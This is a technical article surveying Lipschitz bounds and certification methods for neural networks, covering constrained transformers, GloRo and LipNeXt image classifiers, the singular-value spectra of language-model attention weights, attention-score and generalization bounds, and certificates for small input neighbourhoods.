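Ordinary transformers rescale their tokens with layer normalization, which subtracts a token's mean and divides by its standard deviation. This fixes the size of the tokens, but the division amplifies changes without limit as a token's entries become nearly equal. Even with the common precaution of adding 10⁻⁶ to the variance, each normalization can amplify changes by up to 1,000 times.

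Other designs change the attention formula. Brau and colleagues describe one that replaces the product of query and key with a negative squared distance. It has a Lipschitz bound that worsens as the sequence gets longer. LipsFormer, a 2023 architecture, uses cosine similarity, which ignores the lengths of the vectors.

Furuya and colleagues make attention a small gradient descent step on a convex function. A token x moves to x − ηm, where m is the attention-weighted average of Ay over the tokens y, and the same matrix A is used to compute the attention scores. With the other tokens fixed, the derivative of this step is I − ηC, where C is the covariance matrix of the vectors Ay under the attention weights. The eigenvalues of C lie between 0 and the largest possible ‖Ay‖². If η is at most 2 divided by that maximum, the eigenvalues of I − ηC lie between −1 and 1, so the step never increases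 the distance between two values of x. Choosing η this way still requires a bound on the size of the tokens. The step's sensitivity to changes in the other tokens is also bounded, but that bound can exceed 1.

### A transformer with a bound of 10²⁶⁴

Newhouse and colleagues trained transformers in which every operation has a Lipschitz bound. They removed layer normalization, limited token embeddings to an RMS of 1, and divided the activation function GeLU, a smooth variant of ReLU, by its maximum slope, 1.1289. The network has 24 blocks, alternating between attention and MLP. A standard transformer adds each block's output to its input, which can double the Lipschitz bound even if the block's own bound is 1. This network instead adds 23/24 of the block's input to 1/24 of its output, so a block with a bound of 1 leaves the overall bound unchanged.

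After every training step, the program also shrinks any weight matrix whose spectral norm, rescaled to match RMS, exceeds a chosen cap. One method, spectral normalization, divides the whole matrix by its largest singular value. Another, the soft cap, mainly shrinks the singular values close to the cap. It relies on the Muon optimizer, whose updates have a known maximum spectral norm, so the program can calculate how much shrinking each step requires.

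The networks have 145 million parameters and predict the next token of internet text. Accuracy is the share of tokens they predict correctly.

| Network | Weight cap | Lipschitz bound | Accuracy | Largest activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary baseline | none | none | 39.4% | 148,480 |
| Spectral normalization | 1 | 10 | 21.2% | 14 |
| Soft cap | 8 | 10¹¹⁰ | 36.5% | 292 |
| Spectral normalization | 8 | 10¹³⁴ | 36.2% | 103 |
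| Spectral normalization | 16 | 10²⁶⁴ | 39.5% | 160 |
| LipsFormer | none | 10¹³⁰ | 30.1% | 61 |

The network with a cap of 16 needed 2.8 billion training tokens to match the baseline, four times as many as the others. The same architecture failed to train without a cap, so the caps help stabilize training regardless of what the bound proves.

Computing the bound takes two passes through the network. The first bounds the size of the activations at each layer, because the attention bound depends on it. The second multiplies the Lipschitz bounds of the blocks, allowing for the 23/24 and 1/24 weights. With a cap of 1, no activation can grow beyond 1 and every factor is about 1, so the product does not grow with depth. The final bound of 10 comes mostly from a factor of 8 that scales the logits.

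A cap of 16 gives very different results. Suppose every norm equals 16, and let X be the limit on the activations entering an attention block.

- An MLP block multiplies activations by at most 16 × 16/1.1289 ≈ 227. After averaging with the old value, the limit grows by a factor of about 10.4.
- An attention block, whose output the architecture divides by 3, multiplies activations by at most 16 × 16/3 ≈ 85. After averaging, that is a factor of about 4.5.
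- The limit X therefore grows about 47-fold with each pair of blocks, from 1 at the first attention block to around 10¹⁸ at the twelfth.
- Queries, keys and values can be as large as 16X, so the attention formula gives 256X². The matrices before and after it contribute another 16 × 16, for a block bound of 65,536X². Averaging reduces this to a factor of about 2,731X².

The first attention block multiplies the Lipschitz bound by about 2,700, the second by 6 million and the twelfth by 10⁴⁰. The twelve attention blocks together contribute a factor of 10²⁶², and the twelve MLP blocks, at 11.6 each, contribute another 10¹³. This rough calculation gives about 10²⁷⁵, compared with the reported 10²⁶⁴. For a cap of 8, it gives 10¹³⁷, compared with 10¹³⁴ for spectral normalization.

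Most of the exponent comes from the activations. If X stayed at 1, the same weights would give a bound of about 10⁵⁴. A network twice as deep, with the averaging weights adjusted to match, would have a bound of about 10⁷⁵⁵.

The published bounds have two small flaws. Spectral normalization uses only two rounds of power iteration, so the norms exceed their caps by around 10 percent. The formula for MLP blocks also divides the Lipschitz bound by 1.1289, although the rescaled activation function already has a maximum slope of 1. Correcting the formula would raise the bound of 10 by 6 or 7 percent and make no practical difference to the bound of 10²⁶⁴.

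### Activations of 160 and the true constant

Newhouse and colleagues suspect that their bounds are loose, because no activation in the network with the 10²⁶⁴ bound exceeded 160 on a batch of 393,000 tokens. This is good evidence that the first pass of the calculation is loose, since with every norm at 16 it allows activations of around 10²⁰ by the last layer, nearly 18 orders of magnitude above the observed maximum.

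It is much weaker evidence about the Lipschitz constant, which limits how fast the output can change as the input changes. The function sin(1,000,000x) never exceeds 1 but has a slope of a million at zero. The function x + 1,000,000 takes large values but has a slope of 1, so the baseline's activation of 148,480 does not show that the baseline is more sensitive to its input. Searching for inputs where the output changes quickly, as was done for image classifiers, would be a more direct test because it gives a lower bound on the constant, but the paper reports no such bound for the transformer.

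Even if someone could prove that activations never exceed the observed limit of 160, the certificate would still be too loose to be useful, because setting X = 160 in every attention block gives a bound of about 10¹⁰⁷. The true constant is probably far smaller, but the evidence for this is indirect.

The 10²⁶⁴ bound is too large to be useful. For a logit lead of 10, it certifies the prediction only against input changes smaller than about 10⁻²⁶³, which is far below the smallest positive number in the standard 32-bit floating-point format (about 10⁻⁴⁵).

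Even the bound of 10 is too loose to limit how much the output changes when one token replaces another. The replacement can move the token's embedding by an RMS of up to 2, so the Lipschitz bound allows the output to move by 20. But this network's logits have an RMS of about 8 at most, so no two outputs can differ by much more than 16. The bound is informative only about changes much smaller than replacing a token. Newhouse and colleagues got better results on an easier task, predicting Shakespeare one character at a time. Their transformer of 2 million parameters reached 60 percent accuracy with a bound below 2, and its loss was lower than that of a public baseline that may not have been carefully tuned.

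### Classifiers trained for small norms

The best case for norm products comes from image classifiers. GloRo gives the network one extra output, whose score is the highest that any rival class could reach, according to the norm product, after an input change of length ε. The network is then trained as usual, with the extra output never the correct label. Training can lower the loss by increasing the margins or reducing the norms, so it penalizes steep directions that don't improve accuracy.

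Leino and colleagues compared this with ordinary training. In the table, attacked accuracy is the share of test images that a network still classified correctly after a standard search for harmful changes. Certified accuracy is the share that it provably classifies correctly whatever the change.

| Images and ε | Training | Accuracy | Attacked | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.3 | Ordinary | 99.2% | 96.9% | 0.0% |
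| | GloRo | 99.0% | 97.8% | 95.7% |
| MNIST, 1.58 | Ordinary | 99.0% | 45.4% | 0.0% |
| | GloRo | 97.0% | 81.9% | 62.8% |
| CIFAR-10, 0.141 | Ordinary | 85.7% | 31.9% | 0.0% |
| | GloRo | 77.0% | 69.2% | 58.4% |
| Tiny-ImageNet, 0.141 | Ordinary | 35.9% | 19.4% | 0.0% |
| | GloRo | 35.5% | 32.3% | 22.4% |

The first row is the clearest example of a vacuous bound. The network withstood the attack on almost every image, but the norm product certified none. A little extra training effort makes the bound non-vacuous on MNIST with almost no loss of accuracy. On CIFAR-10, accuracy falls by almost 9 percentage points, and the protection covers only rather small changes. A distance of 0.141, spread evenly over the whole image, changes each pixel by less than one brightness level out of 255.

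Some of the uncertified images are probably robust. If the steepest slope found on CIFAR-10 were the true Lipschitz constant, certified accuracy would rise from 58 to 64 percent. Randomized smoothing, which takes a vote over many noisy copies of each image, also reached 64 percent, but its guarantees hold only with high probability. Smoothing took more than ten hours to certify the 10,000 test images, while the GloRo network took 0.4 seconds.

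Leino and colleagues prove that a global bound need not be a handicap, even though it applies the steepest slope in the whole input space to every image. If some classifier is robust to distance ε at each of a finite set of images, then any two of those images with different labels are more than 2ε apart. For two classes, one can therefore draw a boundary halfway between the nearest images with different labels and score each input by its distance from the boundary, positive on one side and negative on the other. This score has a Lipschitz constant of 1 and exceeds ε in size at every image in the set, so the global constant certifies them all. The theorem does not guarantee that training will find such a function, or that the norm product would be tight for it.

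Newhouse and colleagues compare two CIFAR-10 classifiers, each with three weight matrices and hidden layers of 256 neurons. Both are about 45 percent accurate, but one has a norm product of 15.2 and the other 7,618.8. Those products measure vectors by RMS. In ordinary lengths they are about 0.87 and 435, which are smaller because an image has 3,072 numbers and the output has only ten.

A smaller bound doesn't necessarily give a better certificate. Dividing all the logits by 500 would reduce the larger bound to the smaller one, but the margins would shrink too, so no prediction or certified distance would change. An attack on 2,000 test images gives more convincing evidence, because its success doesn't depend on the scale of the logits. The network with the smaller bound stayed accurate under larger changes. However, the attack doesn't certify robustness, and the two networks also used different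 optimizers, so the norm cap may not explain all of the improvement.

### Scaling up, and the price

Constraining norms limits what a ReLU network can compute. The function |x| has a Lipschitz constant of 1, but computing it as ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) takes two matrices of norm √2, for a product of 2. With the product capped at 1, the same design can only reach |x|/2. GloRo networks do better with an activation that sorts pairs of numbers. The first matrix maps x to the pair (x/√2, −x/√2), the activation puts the larger number first, and the second matrix subtracts the second number from the first and multiplies the difference by 1/√2. The result is exactly |x|, and both matrices have norm 1. Brau and colleagues report that ReLU networks with suitable residual connections can also approximate any single-output function with a Lipschitz constant of 1.

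Many recent designs use orthogonal weight matrices to avoid the misalignment that makes norm products loose. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) keeps each weight matrix orthogonal by multiplying it, at every training step, by another orthogonal matrix close to the identity. A short series approximates this second matrix, and an SVD at the end of each pass through the data removes the accumulated error.

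They also replace convolutions, which combine neighboring pixels, with shifts of part of the data. They prove that a single-channel convolution with wraparound edges preserves all distances only if it has exactly one nonzero weight, equal to 1 or −1. Such a convolution is a shift, possibly with a change of sign.

Most earlier systems of this kind had at most 32 million parameters, and making them larger soon stopped helping. Hu and colleagues trained LipNeXt networks with 1 to 2 billion parameters on ImageNet and still saw gains with size. They report the best certified accuracy to date on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet, and an improvement of up to 8 percent on ImageNet at a distance of 1. Brau and colleagues point out that LipNeXt trains in reduced precision, so its guarantee depends on the arithmetic used throughout training as well as the final certificate.

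More training data also helps, but each further gain takes more data than the last. According to Brau and colleagues, artificially generated training images have raised certified accuracy by up to 8 percent, and each doubling of the training set on CIFAR-10 adds about 5 percent.

None of this progress has reached language models. LipNeXt borrows some of its design from transformers but omits attention because attention's Lipschitz constant is hard to control. Brau and colleagues, who reviewed ten years of work, know of no transformer certified at distances comparable to those for convolutional networks. They consider Lipschitz constraints on transformers more useful for stable training than for certification.

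## Measurements of language-model weights: singular values and certified components

In the Max-of-K model, one direction holds more than 99.9 percent of the query-key matrix's squared Frobenius norm, which is why the split bound works well there. Measurements of pretrained language models have not found a similarly dominant direction in the weights of their attention heads, and the closest match is in the token embeddings.

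### Query-key products

The attention score between two token vectors x and y is xᵀMy/√d_h, where M is the product of the head's query and key matrices, without the embeddings, and d_h is the length of the head's query and key vectors. M has at most d_h nonzero singular values. Lee (2026), in *Compressible Softmax-Attended Language under Incompressible Attention*, computed the singular values of M for every head in five models. Lee also took the SVD of the scores on 256-token passages from five books, after subtracting each row's average, which doesn't change the softmax output.

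The table gives medians across heads. A direction's share is its squared singular value divided by the sum of them all.

| Model | d_h | Top direction of M | Directions for 90% of M | Top direction of the scores | Directions for 90% of the scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 64 | 5% | 49 | 72% | 2 |
| LLaMA-3.2-1B | 64 | 6% | 38 | 43% | 8 |
| LLaMA-3.2-3B | 128 | 4% | 75 | 42% | 11 |
| Qwen-2.5-3B | 128 | 4% | 70 | 41% | 11 |
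| Mistral-7B | 128 | 4% | 66 | 46% | 10 |

In GPT-2, the top two directions of M together hold 10 percent, so the ratio of their singular values is close to 1. Removing the first direction therefore barely lowers the spectral norm. The median shares imply that removing 20 of the 64 directions would still leave about half the original spectral norm.

These spectra are too flat for the split bound to help much, though Lee slightly exaggerates in calling them flat. If the singular values were equal, reaching 90 percent would take 58 of 64 directions, or 116 of 128.

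The scores on real text are concentrated in far fewer directions, which Lee attributes to the inputs. A certificate cannot simply use those directions, because they change with the passage. Keeping 90 percent of the squared norm can also still leave large errors in the attention weights. When Lee kept only the ten strongest directions of the scores and recomputed the softmax, the attention weights in a typical row changed by a total of 0.31 to 0.46. Half of that total is weight that moved between tokens, so 16 to 23 percent of the attention went to the wrong tokens. In the worst row of a typical head, the share was 45 to 66 percent.

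The comparison with Max-of-K is not exact, because that model's query-key matrix includes the embeddings. *How Does Attention Help?* (2026) subtracts the average row from GPT-2's embedding matrix, which has 50,257 rows of 768 numbers, and finds roughly 10 to 30 large singular values, clearly separated from a flat bulk of smaller ones. In the first layer, multiplying the embeddings into M might therefore give a matrix with more concentrated singular values than M alone.

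### Individual weight matrices

Studies of individual weight matrices often compare them with random ones. The Marchenko-Pastur law gives the range of singular values expected of a large random matrix, and values above that range count as outliers, a sign of learned structure. Dewage, Pensky and colleagues (2026) applied this test to 11 models in *Spectral Outliers Reveal Dominant Learned Structure in Transformer Attention*. In LLaMA-2-7B, they counted an average of 1,519 outliers in each 4,096-by-4,096 query matrix, and these accounted for 88 percent of the matrix's squared Frobenius norm.

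The count of 1,519 is probably much too high. Dewage and colleagues estimate the noise level from the median squared singular value, and for a square matrix their estimate puts the usual cutoff at twice that median. In a matrix of pure Gaussian noise, the largest squared singular value is about six times the median, so their rule would label 31 percent of the singular values as outliers. In a matrix of this size, that is about 1,290 singular values, which account for 72 percent of the squared norm. The query matrices exceed these figures, so they have some learned structure, but most of the 1,519 could be noise.

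Removing singular values is more informative. In LLaMA-3-8B, Dewage and colleagues set about 219 of the 1,024 singular values in each value matrix to zero, choosing them at random from below the cutoff. Accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, fell from 66 to 25 percent, the level expected from guessing. Accuracy on HellaSwag, a test of everyday reasoning, fell less, from 82 to 65 percent. In this case, the part that looks like noise is essential for at least one kind of task.

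Even the smallest singular values can matter. Staats, Thamm and Rosenow (2024), in *Small Singular Values Matter*, removed a tenth of the singular values at a time from the language model Pythia. Removing the largest tenth did the most damage. But in the MLP matrices, removing the smallest tenth raised the model's prediction error more than removing a tenth from the middle. They also fine-tuned BERT to answer yes-or-no questions. Removing the smallest tenth before fine-tuning hardly affected the final accuracy, but removing it afterward sharply reduced accuracy.

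One explanation is that inputs can be large in a direction with a small singular value. An input component of 100 in a direction with singular value 0.1 produces an output of size 10, while a component of 1 in a direction with singular value 5 produces only 5. Staats and colleagues found some support for this in the MLP matrices whose smallest singular values fall below the random range. The input directions for those singular values line up unusually well with the main directions of variation in the layer's inputs.

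A norm bound on the remainder holds whether or not the remainder is useful, but these results make it less likely that the remainder will be small compared with the gaps that decide the model's answers. They also rule out deleting the remainder and certifying what is left, a shortcut that looked reasonable for Max-of-K.

Longer training doesn't seem to produce a single dominant direction either. *Diffract* (Borodin, Krylova and colleagues, 2026) tracked the attention heads of a 1-billion-parameter model from 20 billion to 400 billion training tokens. At 20 billion, the spectra had a smooth tail of larger values. From 100 billion onward, they developed outliers and several narrow peaks. Each peak is a group of nearly equal singular values, so a certificate would require removing the whole group before the remainder's norm fell. The MLP matrices kept their smooth tails throughout.

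Borodin and colleagues then trained models further on mathematics, code or other specialized text. This changed the singular directions but hardly changed the singular values, and putting the old singular values back into the specialized model did not affect its quality. A certificate that uses only the norms of separate matrices would therefore give nearly the same bound before and after this training.

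*Complexity-Guided Component-wise Initialization for Language Model Pretraining* (2026) reports that in GPT-2-style models, the attention-output and second MLP matrices become more concentrated in later layers. Their Frobenius norms also rise almost linearly with depth, so a more concentrated matrix doesn't necessarily have a smaller remainder.

### Reading meaning from singular directions

Singular directions can still be meaningful when the spectrum is flat. Franco, Loughridge and Crovella (2026), in *Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features*, trained a small artificial model in which every token is a sum of known feature vectors. When the attention head had to respond to one pair of features, its matrix developed one large singular value, and the two corresponding singular directions matched the features. They prove that this happens when the features are spread evenly in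 all directions. The match is only approximate when the features are correlated.

They also trained a head to respond to 20 pairs of features, with target scores falling in equal steps from 26 to 7. All the features lined up with singular directions, and the singular values followed the target scores. Such a head is easy to interpret, but if its singular values were proportional to the targets, the ratio of the largest to the second largest would be only 26/25. A head that responds to many feature pairs can therefore have a meaningful singular direction for each pair but no dominant direction.

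Some heads may not fit even this description. *Sparse Attention Decomposition Applied to Circuit Tracing* (2024) notes that certain heads detect whether two tokens are identical, which is not a test for a few particular features. A matrix that does this for all tokens would resemble the identity and have no dominant direction, as in the Max-of-K model's value-output path.

The SVD of M breaks an attention score into one term per singular direction:

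xᵀMy = Σ σₖ (x · uₖ)(vₖ · y).

Franco and colleagues examined these terms in GPT-2 and Pythia on sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", which the model should complete with "Mary". For each attended token, they subtracted the average score of the other tokens from its score and counted the terms needed to reach that difference. In the Pythia heads known to be involved in the task, one to four terms were typically enough. Randomly rotating the singular directions while keeping the singular values unchanged removed the effect, which is good evidence that the directions are meaningful.

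A few terms can reach the total even when the other terms are large, because the others can cancel. Suppose the terms are 5, 4, −4, 3 and −3. Their sum is 5, which the first term reaches alone. On another input the negative terms might be zero, and the sum would be 12. A certificate would have to show that the cancellation happens on every allowed input, which counting terms on sampled sentences cannot do.

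The terms that explain the attention also often come from the smallest singular values. Suppose two tokens of length 10 each have an overlap of 3 with a direction whose singular value is σ = 2. That direction contributes 2 × 3 × 3 = 18. Subtracting it leaves the largest singular value, say 50, in the remainder. Outside that direction, each token has squared length 100 − 9 = 91, so the norm bound on the remainder's contribution is 50 × 91 = 4,550. A tighter bound would require proof that the tokens have little overlap with the stronger directions.

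*From Weights to Concepts* (2026) interprets value-output products similarly in CLIP, a model that matches images with text. It treats one set of singular directions as what a head reads from its input and the other as what the head writes to its output. This requires no sample data, but it describes what the head can do. Bounding the head's output still requires a range for the input's overlap with each direction in the first set.

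### The attention-score bound for an open model

Without a dominant direction, a certificate that knows only the length of the inputs has to use the generic bound. In most recent language models, normalization before attention fixes this length at about √d, where d is the number of entries. (Learned scale factors usually follow, and a certificate has to multiply these into the weights.) The score is then at most

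‖M‖ · d/√d_h.

*Rank-Aware Spectral Bounds on Attention Logits for Stable Low-Precision Training* (Emadi, 2026) estimated the norms for four models. Llama-2-13B has d = 5,120 and d_h = 128, so d/√d_h is about 453. Its norm averages 198.4 across layers, which gives a bound of about 90,000. During 100 steps of fine-tuning, no observed score exceeded 0.047 percent of the bound, or about 42 for a layer with the average norm.

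A bound of 90,000 is too loose to determine where a head attends, because a difference of only 10 in attention scores gives one token about 22,000 times as much attention as another.

The last column of the table uses the largest scores Emadi measured in a single run of each model and shows the layer where the bound came closest to being tight.

| Model | Average norm | Bound at that norm | Overestimate |
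|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 83.1 | 16,600 | 37 times |
| Mistral-7B | 4.9 | 1,800 | 46 times |
| Llama-2-13B | 198.4 | 90,000 | 4,800 times |
| Llama-2-70B | 584.2 | 423,000 | 18,000 times |

These numbers are estimates, not certificates. Emadi uses power iteration, which approaches the norm from below, and applies it to the sum of the query-key products of all the heads in a layer. The norm of this sum can be smaller than the norms of the individual products. For example, two heads with products A and −A sum to zero, although each could produce large scores.

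All the models in the table except GPT-2 XL rotate the query and key vectors by an angle that depends on the token's position, which changes the product for each pair of positions. Multiplying the separate norms of the query and key matrices still gives a rigorous bound, because rotations preserve length. Emadi found that the tighter bound from ‖M‖ held in every layer tested, but has no proof that it always holds.

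The bound is loose because it assumes that both tokens point exactly in the head's strongest directions. In Llama-2-13B, a head reads 128 of 5,120 dimensions, and a random vector has on average 2.5 percent of its squared length in those dimensions. Emadi uses this to derive a smaller bound that random token vectors would exceed with probability below one in a million. For Llama-2-13B, this smaller bound is 3 percent of the generic bound but still 65 times what the observed scores required.

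Real token vectors are not random, however. In the first layer of Mistral-7B, they have 3.7 times as much of their squared length as random vectors would in the dimensions used to compute the keys. Emadi's program rescales the scores so that the smaller bound equals 358.4. In a test on Mistral-7B, the largest rescaled scores were 370, 410 and 440 for texts of 1,024, 4,096 and 8,192 tokens. All three exceeded the supposedly one-in-a-million bound, although an extra safety margin kept them within 448, the limit of the 8-bit number format.

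Emadi wanted to prevent such overflows during training, where a loose bound has a practical drawback. Scaling Llama-2-13B's scores by the cautious bound used only 0.5 percent of the available number range. After fine-tuning, the model answered 28.7 percent of a set of science and mathematics questions correctly, compared with 32.7 percent when the program set the scale from observed scores.

### Spectrum-adaptive bounds on generalization error

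*Spectrum-Adaptive Generalization Bounds for Trained Deep Transformers* (Sakai and Imaizumi, May 2026) uses the singular values of trained weights to bound the generalization gap, the difference between a model's loss on its training sample and its true risk. The bound holds with a chosen probability over the random choice of sample. It does not limit what a component can output, and a model with a small gap can still behave arbitrarily badly on a rare input.

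The proof still contains a version of the split. It divides each weight matrix into a low-rank matrix, made up of the pieces with singular values above a threshold, and a remainder with a limited Frobenius norm. It then counts the meaningfully different networks that such matrices can form, since fewer possible networks leave less room for overfitting.

The complexity measure for each matrix is the sum of its singular values, each raised to a power p between 0 and 2. At p = 0 this sum is the rank, and at p = 2 it is the squared Frobenius norm. The bound holds for all choices of p at once, so one can pick the best value for each matrix after training. A p strictly between 0 and 2 could be useful for a matrix with a few large singular values and a quickly shrinking tail.

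Sakai and Imaizumi compared the main terms of their bound with those of an earlier one on small BERT models. Their terms grew more slowly with depth and width. But the best choice was p = 0 for every matrix, so the bound depended only on the ranks and not on how the singular values were distributed. For attention, p = 0 was best partly because each head's products have rank at most 64 by design.

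They consider the bounds likely to be vacuous at this scale. A rough calculation supports them. When only the spectral norms are limited, the main term for L layers of width N and n training examples of T tokens is

N √(L log(nT) / n),

leaving out constants. With 12 layers, a width of 768 and 512 tokens per example, this falls below 1 only after about 180 million examples, even if every omitted constant is 1. The theorem also covers a simplified transformer with one head per layer and no residual connections.

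### Certifying a small neighborhood of one input

Two papers from September 2026 get useful bounds on components of language models by covering far fewer inputs. They start from a set of vectors around one example and calculate a larger set that must contain every possible result.

This can preserve relationships that norms do not capture. Suppose a query is 1 + 0.5t, where t is an unknown number between −1 and 1, and two keys are 3 and 2. The first score lies between 1.5 and 4.5, and the second between 1 and 3. These ranges overlap, so they do not show which score is larger. But both scores depend on the same t, so their difference is 1 + 0.5t, which is at least 0.5, and the first is always larger.

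Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability*, represent sets by polynomials in such unknowns. Multiplying a query by a key gives another polynomial, so this step loses no precision. To certify that a head's most-attended token stays the same, they subtract that token's score from every other token's score and check that the upper bound on each resulting polynomial is negative. On a small model with vectors of length 16, this method certified from 7.5 to over 40 percentage points more cases than a standard verifier that replaces products with linear bounds.

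Zhang and colleagues then examined two first-layer heads of GPT-2 that earlier researchers had identified as detecting repeated words. On 60 sentences with a repeated name, one head attended to the expected token in all 60 and the other in 36. They then allowed every entry of every token vector to change by up to 0.0005. The first head's top token was certifiably stable in all 60 sentences and the second head's in only one, a difference the generic attention-score bound could not have shown. The first head still passed in 95 percent of sentences with changes of up to 0.001, but failed at 0.002.

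The neighborhoods only allow changes of 0.001 to 0.002, though, which is 3 to 7 percent of the change needed to turn a token into its nearest neighbor in the vocabulary. The certificates therefore don't cover sentences that differ by even one word, and each new sentence needs its own calculation.

For layers beyond the first, Zhang and colleagues approximate the earlier layers by a linear function and allow for the error by estimating it from samples and multiplying by a safety factor of 1.5 or 2. They call all their certificates sound, but an estimate from samples can miss the worst case, so the results for deeper layers are not proofs. The layers' spectral norms give a proven bound on the error, but in a four-layer test model this bound was at least 75 times larger than the sampled estimate. Making the method rigorous for deeper layers therefore brings back the looseness of norm bounds.

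The method is also slow on larger models. For GPT-2 medium, which has 355 million parameters, each example took about 45 minutes. The method certified 41 percent of cases, while a search for counterexamples found none in 91 percent of cases.

Ladner and Althoff build sets from synonym substitutions, so these sets include some changes of wording. To certify a replacement network in GPT-2, they combine it with the original MLP into one network that computes the difference between their outputs. Shared errors can cancel because both receive the same input. Bounding the outputs separately would add the two ranges.

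A binary search finds the smallest error bound that the verifier can prove. For a replacement that reconstructs the vectors after layer 1, the largest certified error in any entry was typically below 1. The synonyms change those vectors by about as much, so this error is not negligible. Errors were generally larger for replacements that imitate an MLP, which have to reproduce a computation instead of copying their input.
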